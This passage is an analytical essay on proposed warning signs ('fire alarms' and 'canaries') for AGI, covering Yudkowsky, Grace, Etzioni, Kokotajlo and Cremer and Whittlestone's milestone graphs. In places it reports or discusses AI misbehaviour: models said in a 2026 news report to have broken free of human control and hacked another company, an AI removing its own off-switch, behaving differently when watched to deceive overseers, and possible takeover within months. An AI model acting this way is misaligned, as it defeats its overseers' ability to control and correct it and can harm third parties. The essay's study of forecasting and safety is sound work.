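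A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that most people resolve through common sense. In "The shelf could not hold the encyclopaedia because it was too weak", "it" means the shelf, but if "weak" is changed to "heavy", "it" means the encyclopaedia. There are usually two candidates, so guessing gets about half of them right, and a score between 50 and 60 percent is little better than chance.

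Yudkowsky did not name the conference or the forecaster, but the panel was probably at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel there on 7 January, after a morning of talks about human-level AI. The panellists included Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whom Yudkowsky remembered being present, and Oren Etzioni, who returned to Winograd schemas in 2020. Yudkowsky appears in the meeting's group photograph. The date fits his remark in October that the forecaster had one year left.

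If so, the forecast expired in January 2019, and it held. An unexpected breakthrough a few months after the panel still scored below 80 per cent, though Yudkowsky thought it might have made the forecaster slightly more nervous. A colleague found another paper from about that time with a score of up to 70 per cent. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored about 71 per cent in February 2019. By the end of that year, however, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had reached about 90 per cent by training another language model, RoBERTa, on a much larger collection of similar puzzles. A listener who took the panellist's answer to mean that common sense was a long way off would have been wrong within three years.

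Even a sign with a number attached can be hard to judge. Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a related question, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*. Seventy-seven people made forecasts and the community's figure was 88.7, but the site recorded the result as "Ambiguous". The panellist's version had a similar weakness, because it gave a behaviour and a rough threshold but no particular set of puzzles, and a program's score can vary a good deal between sets.

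There was also no agreement to act if a machine solved the schemas. The panellist had offered them only as an example of something difficult. When a machine did solve them, it passed a fairly clear test without causing alarm, which supports Yudkowsky's view up to a point. But this hardly shows whether such a test could work as an alarm, because nobody had tried to make it one.

Yudkowsky took the silence after his question as evidence that the panellists had no real model of future progress. If they could say what would be impossible in ten years, he thought, they should have had some two-year predictions ready. A reply on LessWrong, *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, agreed with the essay's main thesis but called this unfair. To answer well, it argued, a panellist had to guess whether "very confident" meant 90 per cent or 99, decide what counts as impressive, and then search for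 the least impressive example. They also had to allow for the chance that Hassabis would have DeepMind do whatever they named. Since they would earn little credit for being right and be embarrassed if they were wrong, a careful thinker should have paused and answered tentatively.

The same author argued that long-range predictions don't always depend on short-range ones. For example, the view that current methods can never produce AGI, however many separate tasks they master, rules out very little in the next two years. One commenter compared this to climate scientists, who can predict a warmer century without knowing next month's weather. Another asked why anyone should trust a view of AI that no impressive result could change. That seems the right question, since climate models do make predictions that people can check along the way. A forecaster who expects AGI to be distant should likewise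 be able to say what would count against that view, even if not on the spot in front of an audience.

### What readers said about the alarm itself

Sarah Constantin, who thought AI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, wrote one of the longest replies. She accepted that secret research might be well ahead of published work, but saw little sign of it. New papers surprised her by how little AI could do about as often as by how much, which she would not expect if secret research were far ahead. She also thought that neural networks were still poor at applying what they learned on one problem to another, and that strong AI would need new ideas. She was confident that it would not arrive within five to ten years using only concepts published by 2017.

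Other readers pointed out that none of this contradicted the claim about alarms, and Constantin agreed that she didn't dispute it. One of them suggested that she had described an alarm of her own, which would go off when somebody made the conceptual breakthrough she thought was missing. But that reader had not heard many others name that event. A private alarm may be enough for one person's plans, but it doesn't make it socially acceptable for other people to act.

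Another objection, from a reader, was that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and would presumably ignore the same noise if they had never heard it before. On this view, practice in responding to a sign matters more than how clear the sign is. A community could choose a more or less arbitrary advance in AI and rehearse what to do when it came. The same reader acknowledged that if people should already be working on safety, an alarm meant to start that work would come too late. This is less of a problem if the response is something people would not want to do early, such as halting a particular kind of training run.

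Another commenter, who helped to run surveys of machine-learning researchers, wondered about asking them what their personal fire alarm would be, or what they were sure AI would not do within a given number of years. Researchers who had committed to an answer might find it harder to dismiss the event when it happened. Someone else suggested also asking how much warning each event would give. Sandberg and Bostrom had asked nearly the same thing in 2011 and received scattered answers. A new survey might well have the same result, but it could still be useful because it would put each researcher's answer on record.

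### Do fire alarms work like that?

Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, published the most detailed critique, *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She agreed with about half of the 2017 essay. She did not expect a single event to free everyone to worry about AGI, but she doubted that people needed one, because even real fire alarms seldom work that way.

Part of Grace's evidence was a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with calm actors stayed seated. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, but left quickly once someone in a high-visibility vest told them to. Grace also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. This evidence is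 thin, since the professor behind the rerun told Grace that the team had never written it up, and nobody knows how typical the films are. But the films show that an alarm can ring without making people feel safe leaving.

Grace thought that alarms help in several more ordinary ways. They wake people, make an unbearable noise, and give a nervous person something to point to other than their own judgement. In a school or student residence, they also carry the authority of whoever wrote the rule that everyone must go outside. That person wrote the rule when there was no smoke, and so could be cautious without looking frightened. Someone worried about AI gets a little of the same cover from saying "have you seen GPT-3?" instead of "AI seems scary to me". These effects come in degrees and can reach one person at a time, whereas an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense has to work on everyone at once.

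Grace also read the original experiment more cautiously than Yudkowsky did. Students who had stayed in the room told Latané and Darley that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been hiding embarrassment even from themselves, but Grace pointed to other results that embarrassment explains less well. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. Those who believed others could hear it too were less likely to help, even though the others could not see what they did. In the smoke experiment, the first person in a group took a median of 20 seconds even to notice the smoke, compared with under five for someone alone.

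The groups weren't necessarily wrong. The smoke was harmless, and a person who sees two others unworried has some reason to worry less. Grace preferred to say people are "groupstruck", meaning that being watched hampers them in many ways, and fear of looking afraid is only one of them. It can be just as hard to wear a cape in the street or to correct a professor's equation in front of the class.

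If Grace is right, concern about a danger can grow without any decisive event, as when one person mentions an odd smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. She thought worries about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering had spread in roughly this way, beginning with a few scientists. Even an event as clear as the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce immediate agreement on what to do. Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

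Grace and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what would happen before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as they already were until AGI was very near, so they would have to act on the evidence they had or wait until it was too late. Grace expected evidence and discussion to keep developing, so people could choose when to act along the way. But in a footnote about AI, she wrote that she was more worried than most people and suspected it would be too late by the time everyone agreed to act.

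Grace also argued that fire alarms have to be built, so people who think AI needs one should build it. They should choose measurable benchmarks before anyone has a reason to play them down, and persuade respected authorities to agree on what reaching each one would mean and what precautions should follow. They should then measure progress carefully and publish how far away each benchmark is. These steps would settle most of what a household smoke detector settles, including how people should respond, which the Winograd forecast did not specify.

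Yudkowsky had anticipated something like this. He wrote that nobody had described an alarm and made a convincing case for how much time would remain after it went off and which projects people should start only then. He predicted that if someone did, the next person to try would say something completely different. Grace answered that an authority can settle the disagreement by decree, as a fire brigade does. It is harder to say which projects should wait for the alarm. Leaving a building is easy and nearly always right if there is a fire, but no response is as obvious when an AI passes a benchmark. Grace also granted that an alarm run by an institution need not be any better at detecting danger than the people who ignore it.

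### After ChatGPT

Later events have given some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, AI has now met benchmarks that people once proposed as indicators, but most people did not see this as a sign that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky had predicted this reaction. The explainer adds that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because it made the public more aware of AI and was followed by much more attention to safety. This is closer to what Grace described, since ChatGPT evidently made the subject easier to raise, even though it did not create agreement about how near AGI was.

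The 2026 forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives a newer reason to doubt that a single advance could serve as an alarm. It argues that large leaps now come from one month to the next, but a casual reader of headlines sees only steady progress, much as a racing car at 400 miles an hour looks to a bystander like one at 150. Yudkowsky had worried that people would argue over what each sign meant, whereas the problem here is that they wouldn't notice the sign. Grace's published benchmarks would help people notice, since someone would be responsible for announcing when a system had passed one.

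### What the essay implies about lists of signs

Yudkowsky attributed the three criteria to other people to show that they would come too late, and he offered no list of his own. He mentioned Go only to say that he didn't know what it meant. He did not claim that every item on such a list would be worthless. A sign can be good evidence for someone who understands it and still fail as a fire alarm, because a fire alarm has to convince everyone else as well. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a list will coordinate people than to doubt that it can inform them.

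The closest thing to a list came from one of his readers, who suggested two events that might immediately change public attitudes. One was the arrival of talking home robots that people found uncanny, and the other was an "AI Chernobyl", such as a computer virus using narrow AI to attack a nuclear power station. The second is a sign of danger and an early example of what writers later called a warning shot, although the reader did not say how much damage it would have to do. Neither event requires an AI to deceive anyone.

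## Etzioni's four canaries of 2020

In 2017 Yudkowsky complained that nobody had both described an alarm for AGI and argued convincingly for how much time would remain after it went off. In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who was probably on the panel that Yudkowsky had questioned, named four such alarms in *MIT Technology Review* and asserted that they would leave plenty of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasts of AI progress, answered the article almost paragraph by paragraph in *Response to Oren Etzioni*.

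Etzioni wrote *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* mainly to show that alarm was premature. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* had argued that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence. Nothing that Etzioni would count as a sign of superintelligence had happened, so he concluded that the worry distracted from existing problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination in credit scoring.

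Etzioni treated a canary's collapse as a warning and its survival as reassurance. The second use is harder to justify, because survival is reassuring only if superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive before the canary collapses. That is doubtful for some of his choices. For example, an AI might become very good at AI research without ever learning to drive.

### What he chose and what he ruled out

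The first canary was an AI that could formulate its own learning problems. In ordinary machine learning, people decide what a system should learn, collect and label the examples, and choose how to measure its errors. The machine then finds the statistical patterns. Etzioni compared this to baby penguins, which eat fish that their parents have caught and digested for them. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, frames her own learning. She has a reason to learn (independence from her parents), makes a plan, notices that she parked at the wrong angle and uses her instructor's advice.

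The second canary was self-driving cars. Etzioni thought companies should deploy limited versions as soon as they reduced accidents, but he counted only "human-level driving" as the warning sign. The third was an AI doctor. Software could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but a doctor also has to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues.

The fourth canary was a limited version of the Turing test. Etzioni had told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." The question resembles the Winograd schemas from the 2017 panel, but solving such puzzles would not be enough to pass Etzioni's test. Alexa would have to hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic".

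Etzioni excluded the full Turing test because it would come too late. A machine that passed it would already be human-level AI, and many computer scientists believed superintelligence would quickly follow. He excluded Go, poker and the shooting game Quake 3 because people had done most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution. Yudkowsky had been somewhat impressed by the general methods behind AlphaGo. Etzioni agreed that such methods were general, but thought each new use still took years of human effort.

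Kokotajlo agreed that success at games was far from conclusive, but thought the article exaggerated how much help machines needed. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by giving it a vast amount of text from the internet, which he said involved less spoon-feeding than his own education.

### Where deception stands

None of the four canaries is a sign of deception. Etzioni considered impersonation but did not require it. He distinguished the AI doctor from the Turing test by explaining that the doctor "would not have to fool a patient into thinking it is human".

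The fourth canary is named after the Turing test, in which a machine impersonates a human, but it doesn't require impersonation. Alexa's owner knows that Alexa is a machine, and Etzioni wanted to know whether Alexa understood what the word "it" referred to. The article also discusses poker but never mentions bluffing, and Etzioni's reason for dismissing the game would still apply if players had to show their cards.

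Strategic deception is absent too, although it matters to one of his proposals. Etzioni wanted people to respond to a fallen canary by designing robust "off-switches". A commenter on Aryeh Englander's notes of 25 February, *New article from Oren Etzioni* (Englander 2020), pointed out that an off-switch is trivial to design if the system isn't trying to stop anyone pressing it, but quite hard if the AI knows about the switch and can remove it. Engineers would therefore need to know whether a system resists control or hides what it is doing, and a fallen canary, such as a car that drives as well as a person, gives no evidence either way.

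Etzioni knew that people could use AI to deceive. In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an interview published in October 2020 by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he described criminals who imitate a boss's voice to get an employee to transfer money. He feared that faked news, audio and video had put "the fabric of reality" under siege. But he treated this as a harm that had already begun, and did not suggest that better forgeries would mean AGI was closer.

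### How precise the canaries were

| Canary | What behaviour? | In what system and setting? | Above what threshold? | Decided by whom? | With what response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning problems | Chooses what to learn, gathers data, uses feedback | Any machine-learning system | None given | Not stated | Design off-switches, identify red lines |
| Self-driving cars | Drives safely, including in unusual situations | Cars among human drivers and pedestrians | "Human-level" | Not stated | The same |
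| AI doctor | Interviews patients, weighs complications, consults colleagues | Medical practice | Close to human doctors on a wide range of tasks | Not stated | The same |
| Limited Turing test | Holds a conversation that shows understanding | Alexa or a similar assistant | "Substantive" | Not stated | The same |

Unlike the survey respondents, Etzioni said what people should do when a milestone arrived, as the last column shows. One canary seems to be enough to trigger his response, since he wrote of "a canary" collapsing. The thresholds are the weak point. A reader of Englander's notes asked what percentage Etzioni wanted on the language test and what he would do "when gpt-5 hits it". Another joked that people could protect the status quo by holding robot drivers and doctors to a standard no human could meet, then moving it whenever a machine came close.

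### The canaries in late 2026

The evidence that a canary has fallen is strongest for the fourth. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio believed that the latest language models already passed the Turing test itself. GPT-4.5 later did well in Jones and Bergen's five-minute version. Holding a substantive conversation with someone who knows they are talking to a machine is easier than passing either test. Etzioni's sentence was about Alexa, but he plainly meant it as an example.

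Self-driving cars are harder to judge, though their record is far better documented. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If "human-level" refers to the rate of injuries, the cars are well past it.

But on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

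These are the kind of unusual situations Etzioni had in mind, and most human drivers would know not to go around a police car blocking the road. He also separates the two standards in his article, where he recommends using self-driving cars once they reduce accidents but says the canary falls only later. On that reading, Waymo has met the condition for putting cars on the road, while the canary has weakened but not yet fallen.

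Commenters on Englander's post had disagreed about this in 2020. One thought cars could already drive at least as well as a texting teenager. Another replied that handling strange objects and events was the main difficulty, and that safety figures from easy conditions would not settle the question. John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni for Stanford HAI, worried that juries would punish a car for a mistake that an attentive person would have avoided, even if the car was far safer on average. Etzioni shared this worry, and thought the number of lives saved should decide whether to use the technology. That is a sensible rule for regulators, but it can't be used to judge when a car drives like a person.

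The first canary matters most for the pace of AI. In 2020, even Kokotajlo expected that AI would probably take more than ten years to frame learning problems impressively. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that by November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just led many people to reconsider how soon they expected very advanced AI.

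Whether this counts depends on how much of the problem an AI has to formulate. In the Stanford interview, Etzioni described a program that decides what it wants to learn, labels the data and formulates the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to make a model better at chemistry, and the AI chooses the data, the loss function and the tests. The AI has done nearly everything on Etzioni's list, but the researcher supplied the reason for doing it. Someone who cares about technical skill would probably say that this warning sign has appeared, while someone who takes "wants to learn" literally could say that it hasn't.

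The evidence on AI doctors is thinner. A general chatbot can question a patient and discuss complications, but Etzioni asked for something close to a human doctor's abilities across many tasks and unexpected circumstances. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice, according to the news site Tech Policy Press. That doesn't settle whether chatbots meet Etzioni's standard, since human doctors also give bad advice. Settling it would require comparing the two on similar patients and deciding whether a doctor who can't physically examine anyone could count.

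Englander had also noticed that safety concerns might prevent people from deploying a capable system. An AI doctor could then be feasible for years before anyone saw one at work, just as a StarCraft champion could be feasible but go unbuilt because no company was interested.

### Would there be ample time?

The article's most important claim is that after a canary falls, people would have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and to identify red lines they don't want AI to cross. Etzioni didn't say how many years he meant or give an argument for the claim.

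Kokotajlo agreed that the first canary and the AI doctor would be real signs, but thought that human-level AI would be close by the time either arrived. In that case people should start preparing earlier, since the work might take many years. Kokotajlo also accused Etzioni of contradicting himself, claiming he had already said that AGI would not be far away when the canaries collapsed. This is slightly unfair, because Etzioni had said only that the canaries would give early warning of breakthroughs. But he had introduced them as an answer to what would show that superintelligence was "around the corner", and it is hard to see how one event could show that and also leave ample time.

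Englander argued more cautiously that people should worry a lot sooner if the gap between the canaries and AGI was shorter than Etzioni supposed. Englander thought other experts expected a shorter gap. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the length of the gap, and neither side had data on it.

A commenter on Englander's notes compared the plan to a student who gets an assignment in August that is due in March and decides to start when it snows. Snow is a sign that March is coming, though not a very good one, and it doesn't help with the assignment. The commenter also imagined that self-driving cars needed only 100 million hours of recorded driving, which a company could collect in five years. The canary would then die at a roughly predictable time, and the commenter asked what people could do about AI risk at that point that they couldn't do already.

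Some safety work might be easier in five years, when researchers would have more capable systems to study. But a reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed to work that can't wait. Several lines of research might lead to AGI, and some might produce systems that are easier to make safe than others. Learning which ones do is useful only long before AGI is near, while researchers can still change direction.

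Etzioni also objected to preparing for a very unlikely disaster just because it would be terrible. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong could be infinite. He added that one could equally invent a god who punishes every Christian act. Kokotajlo replied that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small, but it was much larger than the chance of a car accident on any given day, and people don't consider wearing a seat belt a Pascal's wager.

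That reply works only if the probability is of an ordinary size, which Etzioni denied. Englander, who had studied the wager, doubted that a principled line separates risks worth planning for from risks too improbable to consider. But the argument about timing doesn't depend on where that line falls. Someone sure that AGI is 40 years away still has a reason to start preparing now if the preparation will take 50 years.

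Kokotajlo's other comparison, made in the early weeks of COVID-19, was to pandemics. Under Etzioni's rule, a government could wait to fund disease control until a local outbreak began to spread quickly, because such an outbreak always precedes a pandemic. The comparison shows that work may need to start before even a perfectly reliable sign appears.

If the fourth canary fell in about May 2023, when Bengio said that language models could pass the Turing test, people have had about three and a half years so far under Etzioni's rule. That was not enough to make control of AI systems reliable. In July 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that models trained to look for security flaws had hacked another company on their own. The incident alone doesn't show whether people wasted the time or the problem was harder than designing an off-switch.

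If the first canary is the one that matters, there may be much less time. In Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. But six to twelve months would not be ample time for anything on Etzioni's list, and even the period to 2030 would be short for a problem researchers have worked on for years.

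### What Etzioni said later

OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months after the article appeared, and Etchemendy asked Etzioni about it in the Stanford interview. Etzioni called its behaviour remarkable but compared the excitement to that over the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic. People had expected human-level intelligence to follow soon, but some fifty years later it still hadn't. GPT-3 only estimated which word was likely to come next, and in his view it did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He concluded that the canaries "haven't yet fallen", though he did not want people to be complacent.

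Etzioni did not add a fifth canary. He thought the first was probably the most interesting, and Etchemendy thought it was the best. They disagreed about the full Turing test. Etchemendy objected that it depends on fooling people, and that the programs that had done well were designed to mislead, for instance by changing the subject when they couldn't give a sensible answer. He credited the intelligence in such cases to the programmers.

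Etzioni agreed that the test as people usually ran it was a test of human gullibility, a phrase he credited to the journalist John Markoff. His own version, which Etchemendy called "the Etzioni test", would begin with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay, and move on to small talk only if the program did well. It would have been a stricter sign than a pleasant conversation with Alexa, and much of it would have had a printed mark scheme. But he also wanted the program to make the same mistakes as people. A program that knew the right answers would have to get some wrong on purpose, so the test would again require the impersonation he had set aside for the AI doctor.

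His later remarks bear on the canaries less directly. At the end of 2023 he told the news site GeekWire that the year had been "a wake-up call", and that he didn't think anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly and dramatically progress would come in the form of ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2020 that the signs would come well ahead of the danger. If the arrival of fluent conversation surprised specialists, they could also misjudge how long it takes to get from that to AGI.

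By early 2026 he was stressing reliability. He told GeekWire that an AI agent might save someone an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. In his view, AI systems were "still tools" and "artificial reliability" was some way off. That standard would help explain why someone could see Waymo's record and still think the second canary was alive.

In October 2026 Etzioni debated Tegmark, whose book he had been answering in 2020. According to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, they disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error caused OpenAI's breakout that summer. They agreed that companies could not regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Their disagreement was about danger, so the four canaries, which all concern what an AI can do, could not have helped to settle it.

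### A request for other lists

In April 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had come across Etzioni's canaries, asked users of an online forum what other sources had identified warning signs for AGI. The one person who answered recommended AI Impacts' list of reasons people give for thinking that current methods will not lead to human-level AI, and suggested turning each reason into a warning sign. For example, if a sceptic says that current methods can't build good causal models, then an AI that builds them is a warning sign.

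This inversion would produce many more signs than Etzioni's four, and a sceptic would already have said that each one mattered. But even if AGI requires causal models, an AI that has them isn't necessarily close to AGI, because several other obstacles may remain. Anyone using such a list as a warning would need to know how the obstacles depend on one another, a problem that Cremer and Whittlestone took up when they developed the idea of canaries further. Deception would appear on an inverted list only if a sceptic had named it as something that current methods could not do.

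## Canaries worked out from expert interviews, 2020 and 2021

A list of everything current AI cannot do would contain too many warning signs to watch. One way to shorten it is to look for an obstacle whose removal would also remove several others. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, raised this possibility in a May 2018 podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He thought that many of the abilities researchers were working on might share a "common factor", such as a good model of the world, and that once someone achieved it, the other abilities might follow.

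Dafoe also spoke of a "canary in the coal mine", but his was more personal. He used to end conversations about AI by telling friends not to worry, because machines were still worse than people at Go. When DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, this canary "keeled over and died". Dafoe had planned to start working on AI after getting tenure, but decided not to wait and contacted Nick Bostrom. The alarm worked well for him because the test was clear and he responded promptly, though he seems to have recognised it as an alarm only afterwards. It had nothing to do with deception. He listed "social network mapping and manipulation" among the areas where AI might become superhuman early, but did not suggest watching for it as a warning.

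Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, cite this interview and the article by Etzioni that inspired their use of the word "canary". Dafoe and Etzioni had each chosen canaries by their own judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a procedure that a group of experts could follow and that would record their reasons.

### From obstacles to arrows

The procedure starts with an event that people want to be warned about, such as HLMI, the automation of half of all jobs, or a particular harm to society. The organisers ask experts from several fields what obstacles must be overcome before it can happen, and turn each obstacle into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. They advise against asking machine-learning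 researchers directly for milestones on the way to HLMI, because that is outside their expertise.

The experts then draw a graph, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow further progress on B. They can vote if they don't agree. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries, because reaching one of them should make many others easier. In symbols, let a(i, j) be 1 if an arrow runs from milestone i to milestone j, and 0 if not. With n milestones, the number of arrows leaving i is

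out(i) = a(i, 1) + a(i, 2) + … + a(i, n)

A small graph of six milestones, using arrows that Cremer and Whittlestone propose, is enough to try this out. They suggest that a system needs compact representations before it can have a flexible memory, since raw input is too bulky to store. With flexible memory, a system can retrieve and change what it has stored, which lets it reinterpret old data, keep learning over time, handle changing data, and draw analogies between new observations and earlier ones.

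| Milestone | Arrows in | Arrows out | Milestones that depend on it, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact representations | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Flexible memory | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinterpreting old data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Continual learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning from changing data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing analogies | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Flexible memory has the most outgoing arrows, so it is the canary. Compact representations have only one outgoing arrow, even though the other five milestones all depend on them. In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone identified canaries only by the highest number of outgoing arrows. In 2021, they also included bottlenecks, which are milestones that must be reached before an important later one. Compact representations would count as a canary under that rule.

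The counts also depend on which milestones the experts name. Cremer and Whittlestone think that compact representations also underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. Adding those three to the small graph gives compact representations four outgoing arrows, the same number as flexible memory, although neither ability has changed. A group with more linguists might name five separate language skills and put compact representations well ahead.

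Another choice is whether an arrow from A to B means only that A makes B easier or, more strictly, that B is impossible without A. This matters to anyone who, like Etzioni, is reassured by a canary that is still alive. If flexible memory is merely helpful, a system might learn to draw analogies without it.

### The trial on human-level AI

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on HLMI, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This definition is less demanding than the 2016 survey's, because the machine doesn't have to outperform people.

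The milestones came from 25 interviews Cremer carried out in 2019 and early 2020. According to Cremer and Whittlestone, nine of the experts worked in machine learning, five in computer science with a specialism in AI, three in philosophy, two in cognitive psychology, two in mathematics, and one each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. Cremer asked them what deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind most recent AI) would never be able to do, and whether they saw limits that others seemed not to notice.

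Cremer's *Deep limitations?* (2021) counts 40 limitations that the experts named, while the two papers on canaries print a table of 34. The entries range from constructing grammatical sentences to experiencing the world from a first-person perspective. Some overlap because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms.

The two of them then drew the graph without the experts, and in 2021 proposed three candidate canaries. The first combined variable binding with disentanglement. Variable binding means attaching symbols to what a system has learned so that it can reuse them, much as a reader can understand both "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog". Disentanglement means separating the components of an observation, such as a cup's colour and its shape. The second was flexible memory. The third, added after the 2020 version, was positing unobservables, which means using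 concepts that can't be seen in a scene, such as the number of objects in it.

None of the candidates came with a test, and until someone develops one, two judges could disagree about the same system. By late 2026, for example, a chatbot could save notes about a user and look them up weeks later. This seems to fit the description of flexible memory as the ability "to store, recognise, and re-use" knowledge. But saving a note doesn't change the underlying network, so a strict judge could say that the system has only been given access to external notes. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone suggested developing benchmarks for each canary and asking forecasters when systems would reach them.

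The graph also reflects the pessimists' side of a dispute among the people Cremer interviewed. They thought deep learning lacked essential insights, while the optimists expected more data and computing power to overcome many of its limits. An optimist's graph might therefore have arrows from computing power to nearly everything else, which would make computing power the canary.

Later evidence favours the optimists so far. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a study by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the limits of AI as of September 2025 and reports that much of the progress on them had come from scaling up computing. Someone who spent those years waiting for a breakthrough in memory could have missed the main cause of the progress.

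### Deception and other minds

None of the 34 entries in the table concerns deception, manipulation or the ability to model what other people believe. The closest is positing unobservables. When Cremer and Whittlestone proposed it as a canary in 2021, they gave "numerosity or intentionality" as examples of unobservable concepts. They don't explain "intentionality", but it could include what a person intends, and a system that tracked that would have part of what it needs to deceive someone. The table's entry for this ability mentions only unobservable phenomena, particularly in "representing and navigating environments". Reading comprehension also comes close, since it includes the relations between characters in a story.

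Two other entries, metric identification and interpretability, have more to do with danger. Metric identification means finding a measure of success that leads a system to do the task as people intended. The furniture shop's software went wrong because it lacked such a measure. Interpretability is people's ability to understand what happens inside a network, which could help them tell strategic deception from a misleading appearance.

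Both entries are in the table, but neither has a node on the 2021 graph. Some other abilities, including conscious perception, are also missing from the graph. An ability without a node can't have outgoing arrows, so none of these could become a canary.

### Bots that mislead voters

Deception does appear in Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration, which is about people using social bots to manipulate elections. They describe how a study of this would go but did not carry it out.

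The organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns, including consulting firms and government bodies that operate fake accounts, and ask what technical problems still limit the campaigns' influence on voters. One plausible answer is that people stop chatting when they realise they are talking to a bot. Bots with better language skills could hold their attention longer, which would make manipulation cheaper. Specialists in machine learning, language development and evolutionary biology would then break language down into milestones and draw the arrows between them. Cremer and Whittlestone give sentiment analysis, software that detects the attitude or emotion in a piece of writing, as an example of a canary that might result.

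The illustration involves deception in two senses, since the bot passes as a human and the campaign uses it to mislead voters. But people are the deceivers, because the bot does exactly what its owners want. The canary is progress in sentiment analysis, which isn't deceptive. A hotel chain might use the same software to sort its reviews. Such progress would warn of what manipulators might soon be able to do, but it wouldn't suggest that any AI system was working against the people in charge of it.

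Cremer and Whittlestone discuss how to respond to warning signs in more detail than most writers on the subject. They suggest that regulators could monitor research on sentiment analysis or restrict access to it. They also want canaries to give the public time to debate a technology before companies deploy it, perhaps through citizens' juries or open consultations like those Taiwan has held on technology policy.

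They don't say how good sentiment analysis would have to become before any of this happened. Companies were already using it in 2021, so its existence alone could not be the signal. The interviews could also be difficult because they depend on honest answers from people whose job is to run fake accounts.

### Could deception be a canary?

The method seems likely to pass over deception even when an expert names it, because a canary is an ability that many others build on. This is an inference from how the arrows work, and Cremer and Whittlestone do not discuss it. Strategic deception relies on many other abilities. To deceive its overseer over any length of time, a system needs some idea of what the overseer believes, a memory good enough to keep its account consistent, and the ability to behave differently when someone is watching. On the HLMI graph, deception might have incoming arrows from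 positing unobservables, flexible memory and context-sensitive decision making, and one outgoing arrow, to negotiation. Flexible memory has at least five outgoing arrows on the full graph, so deception would rank far below it.

A milestone can depend on other abilities and still be a canary. In the graph, flexible memory depends on compact representations, and Cremer and Whittlestone think positing unobservables depends on forming abstract concepts. Both qualify because a lot also depends on them. The inference about deception therefore holds only if little else depends on deception. That seems right for HLMI, since a machine could do science, keep accounts and drive a lorry without ever misleading anyone.

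However, deception was already missing from the table before anyone drew an arrow. Cremer had asked what deep learning could not do, and someone who feared that AI would deceive people was unlikely to name its inability to deceive as a limitation. That choice of question probably explains deception's absence from the trial better than the counting of arrows does.

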